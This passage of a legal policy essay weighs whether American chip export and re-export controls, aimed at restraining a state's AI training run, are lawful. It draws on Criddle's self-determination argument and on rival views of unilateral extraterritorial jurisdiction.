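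If an embargo on nearly all trade wasn't unlawful intervention, refusing to sell 650 chips to N almost certainly isn't. N would do better to look for a trade agreement that the refusal breaks. But the Court ruled only on the measures before it, so N might have a stronger case if members withheld ordinary processors from its hospitals until it signed.

Dodge reaches a similar conclusion about American chip controls on jurisdictional grounds. He thinks the limits on exports from the United States are lawful because they regulate conduct on American territory. He quotes Tom Ruys and Cedric Ryngaert, who argue in a study of sanctions that denying foreigners access to American markets usually takes away only a privilege.

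Criddle doubts that the rule against intervention helps much against extraterritorial law either. Such laws usually regulate private parties and don't try to extort anything from their governments. They usurp the other state's power to make law only if that state alone has it, which is the point in dispute. He therefore looks for a different legal basis.

### Criddle's argument from self-determination

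Criddle's argument has four steps:

1. Every people has a right to self-determination, whether or not it was ever a colony.
2. This right entitles it to choose the laws and institutions that govern it on its own territory.
3. If a foreign state makes law for a people that has not accepted it, that people is under alien rule.
4. States therefore act unlawfully when they make such law for people abroad.

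The right of self-determination grew out of the struggle against colonial rule, and some lawyers think it hardly applies outside that setting. Criddle points to the two human rights covenants of 1966, which give it to "all peoples". He counts the nationals of a state, taken together, as a people.

The claim about alien rule depends on the republican idea that freedom means having no master, so a foreign law can violate self-determination even if it benefits the people it governs. Criddle thinks even an unenforced law can violate it, because people may obey out of fear of arrest when they travel, or to stay on good terms with a powerful state.

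He allows two main exceptions. A state may make law for its own citizens abroad, as Japan does for murder, provided it gives them full political rights. It may also enforce rules that the other state's people have accepted through a treaty or customary law. An American court could convict a Liberian of torture committed in Liberia, for example, because international law already forbids torture everywhere.

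Criddle's cases show why he distrusts the usual grounds. China's 2020 security law for Hong Kong applies to foreigners abroad, and the authorities used it to charge Samuel Chu, an American citizen who ran a pro-democracy group in Washington. Chinese officials could claim that foreign agitation causes unrest at home, which sounds like an appeal to effects or the protective principle. If each government may decide for itself what threatens it, governments can use those grounds to justify censorship as well as export controls.

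On this argument, the American re-export rule wrongs the people of Country N when it requires the reseller there to get a licence from Washington, unless N has accepted the rule. It likewise wrongs the people of Singapore when it governs the distributor. The argument applies even if the United States has a good reason for the rule.

### Freedom from the rule instead of a say in it

Criddle's argument is close to the all-subjected principle, since on both views it is objectionable to govern people by laws they had no part in making. But Criddle gives the right to a people as a whole, not to each person. He concludes that individuals have no right to be free of foreign law, because human rights treaties give citizens a vote only in their own state.

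The remedy differs too. Under the all-subjected principle, the reseller could demand a vote on the re-export rule, whereas under Criddle's argument, N's people could demand that the rule stop applying in N. Giving the reseller a vote wouldn't be enough, because N as a whole would still not have chosen the law. Andrić would accept either remedy. Beckman would say that the American rule never had authority in N, while Criddle thinks that enacting it is already a wrong.

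Singapore could also remove the objection by passing the same export rule. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, examine the powers that governments such as South Korea's and Taiwan's have to control chips under their own law. If Singapore used a similar power, the distributor would be obeying her own parliament. N still wouldn't get its server, and N's people would have no more say than before.

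Criddle warns that the European Union's regulation of its own imports can become foreign rule in practice. Its market is so valuable that foreign companies adopt its product standards and then press their own governments to do the same. He thinks the Union should cooperate with other states to meet their reasonable objections. By analogy, states that control the chip supply should consult N if they use it to shape N's policy. This would give the head of N's laboratory more than the legal accounts of subjection do, but a duty to cooperate is vague, and the suppliers would still make the final decision.

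It is also unclear when a people has accepted a rule. Criddle doubts that weaker states always agree freely when a powerful one threatens to regulate them anyway. If N accepted the re-export rule because it would otherwise get no chips, the rule might satisfy treaty law and still fail his test.

### Acting alone for everyone's benefit

Criddle looks at the people a law governs, but a law may also protect people. Dodge's *Extraterritoriality and Self-Determination* objects that foreign cartels, terrorists and election hackers can stop a people from running its own affairs, so a law against them may be an exercise of self-determination. A law against an AI training run in N may be one too if the run endangers everyone, since a people that no longer exists can't govern itself. Dodge also thinks Criddle gets the law wrong, because states have long accepted the six grounds in practice and a general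 principle taken from decolonisation can't simply override them.

Ryngaert, in *Extraterritorialities in Occupied Worlds*, makes a broader case for states that act alone. International bodies often fail to protect things everyone needs, such as a stable climate, because major states refuse to take part. If one state then applies its own law abroad, that may be better than no action. Ryngaert thinks this is easier to justify if the international community has already recognised the thing as worth protecting. He also suggests treating such laws as temporary pressure until states agree on common ones.

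Small states do this as well. In 2014 Singapore made companies liable for burning forests in Indonesia, because the smoke drifted across the sea. Ganesh (2017), in *Unilateral Jurisdiction to Provide Global Public Goods*, uses this example to defend such laws. Like Criddle, he starts from the idea that freedom means not being subject to another's will. He argues that a state must provide its people with certain public goods, and may make law for foreigners when that is necessary to do so. It needn't first prove that it has suffered harm. But it must answer legal challenges before an international court, and it takes on human rights duties towards the foreigners it governs.

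Ryngaert admits that powerful states may pass off their own interests as humanity's, and Criddle thinks they usually do. The European Union and the United States extended their competition laws abroad after failing to win support for a treaty, which suggests that other states didn't share their priorities. The benefits may go mainly to the states that make the rules, and critics say that European privacy law has held back online business in Africa. China and Russia can also claim to legislate for the common good, and Criddle expects everyone to be less free if they all do.

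The present chip controls don't obviously pass Ryngaert's test. No treaty recognises a limit on training compute as a common good, and the American government can hardly claim to be enforcing a rule for the world when it has resisted moves towards global governance of AI that might produce one. An AI agreement that most states had joined would come much closer to passing.

### When one holdout could endanger everyone

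Criddle argues that states can protect themselves without making law for foreigners. They can control their own exports and hold other states to the existing customary duty to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm across borders. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that damaged land in the United States. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on the subject also cover a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people see the danger from AI.

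N may therefore owe its neighbours precautions even though it never joined the AI agreement. It would have to consult states that its run might harm, and if they disagreed about the facts, either side could ask for an impartial fact-finding commission. If N broke this duty, the states it endangered might be able to take countermeasures, which they couldn't do merely because N exceeded the agreement's cap. But if consultations failed, the 2001 articles would leave the final decision to N, provided it took the other states' interests into account. That rule is reasonable for a smelter but much harder to accept when a mistake could kill everyone.

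But an American statute against N's training run wouldn't solve this problem either, because N's government controls its own police. Criddle makes the same point about cyberattacks, for which American prosecutors have charged dozens of Chinese and Russian hackers but caught few. A lack of chips would stop N, and supplier states can cause one with export laws that apply only on their own territory. Criddle's limits would therefore barely hinder members trying to stop a holdout from training a model.

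They would have worse consequences if the holdout were a supplier. Suppose every government with a chip industry agreed to restrict sales except one, which let its factory sell to anyone. If the danger were real, waiting for that country's consent would let it decide whether everyone else survived. Ryngaert's approach fits this case better, because it would let other states forbid the dangerous sales. Criddle could reply that those states should instead stop supplying the factory with machines and software. This would respect the country's right to make its own laws, but it might ruin the whole factory to prevent a few sales, and the machines already installed might keep running for some time.

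A narrow foreign law could therefore do less damage than a lawful embargo. To justify such a law, the states that made it would need good evidence of a catastrophic danger, and they should accept Ganesh's condition that a court be able to hear challenges from the people they regulate. N could make a similar law for American and Chinese laboratories but couldn't enforce it, so its best chance of restraining them would be to bring its own case before that court.
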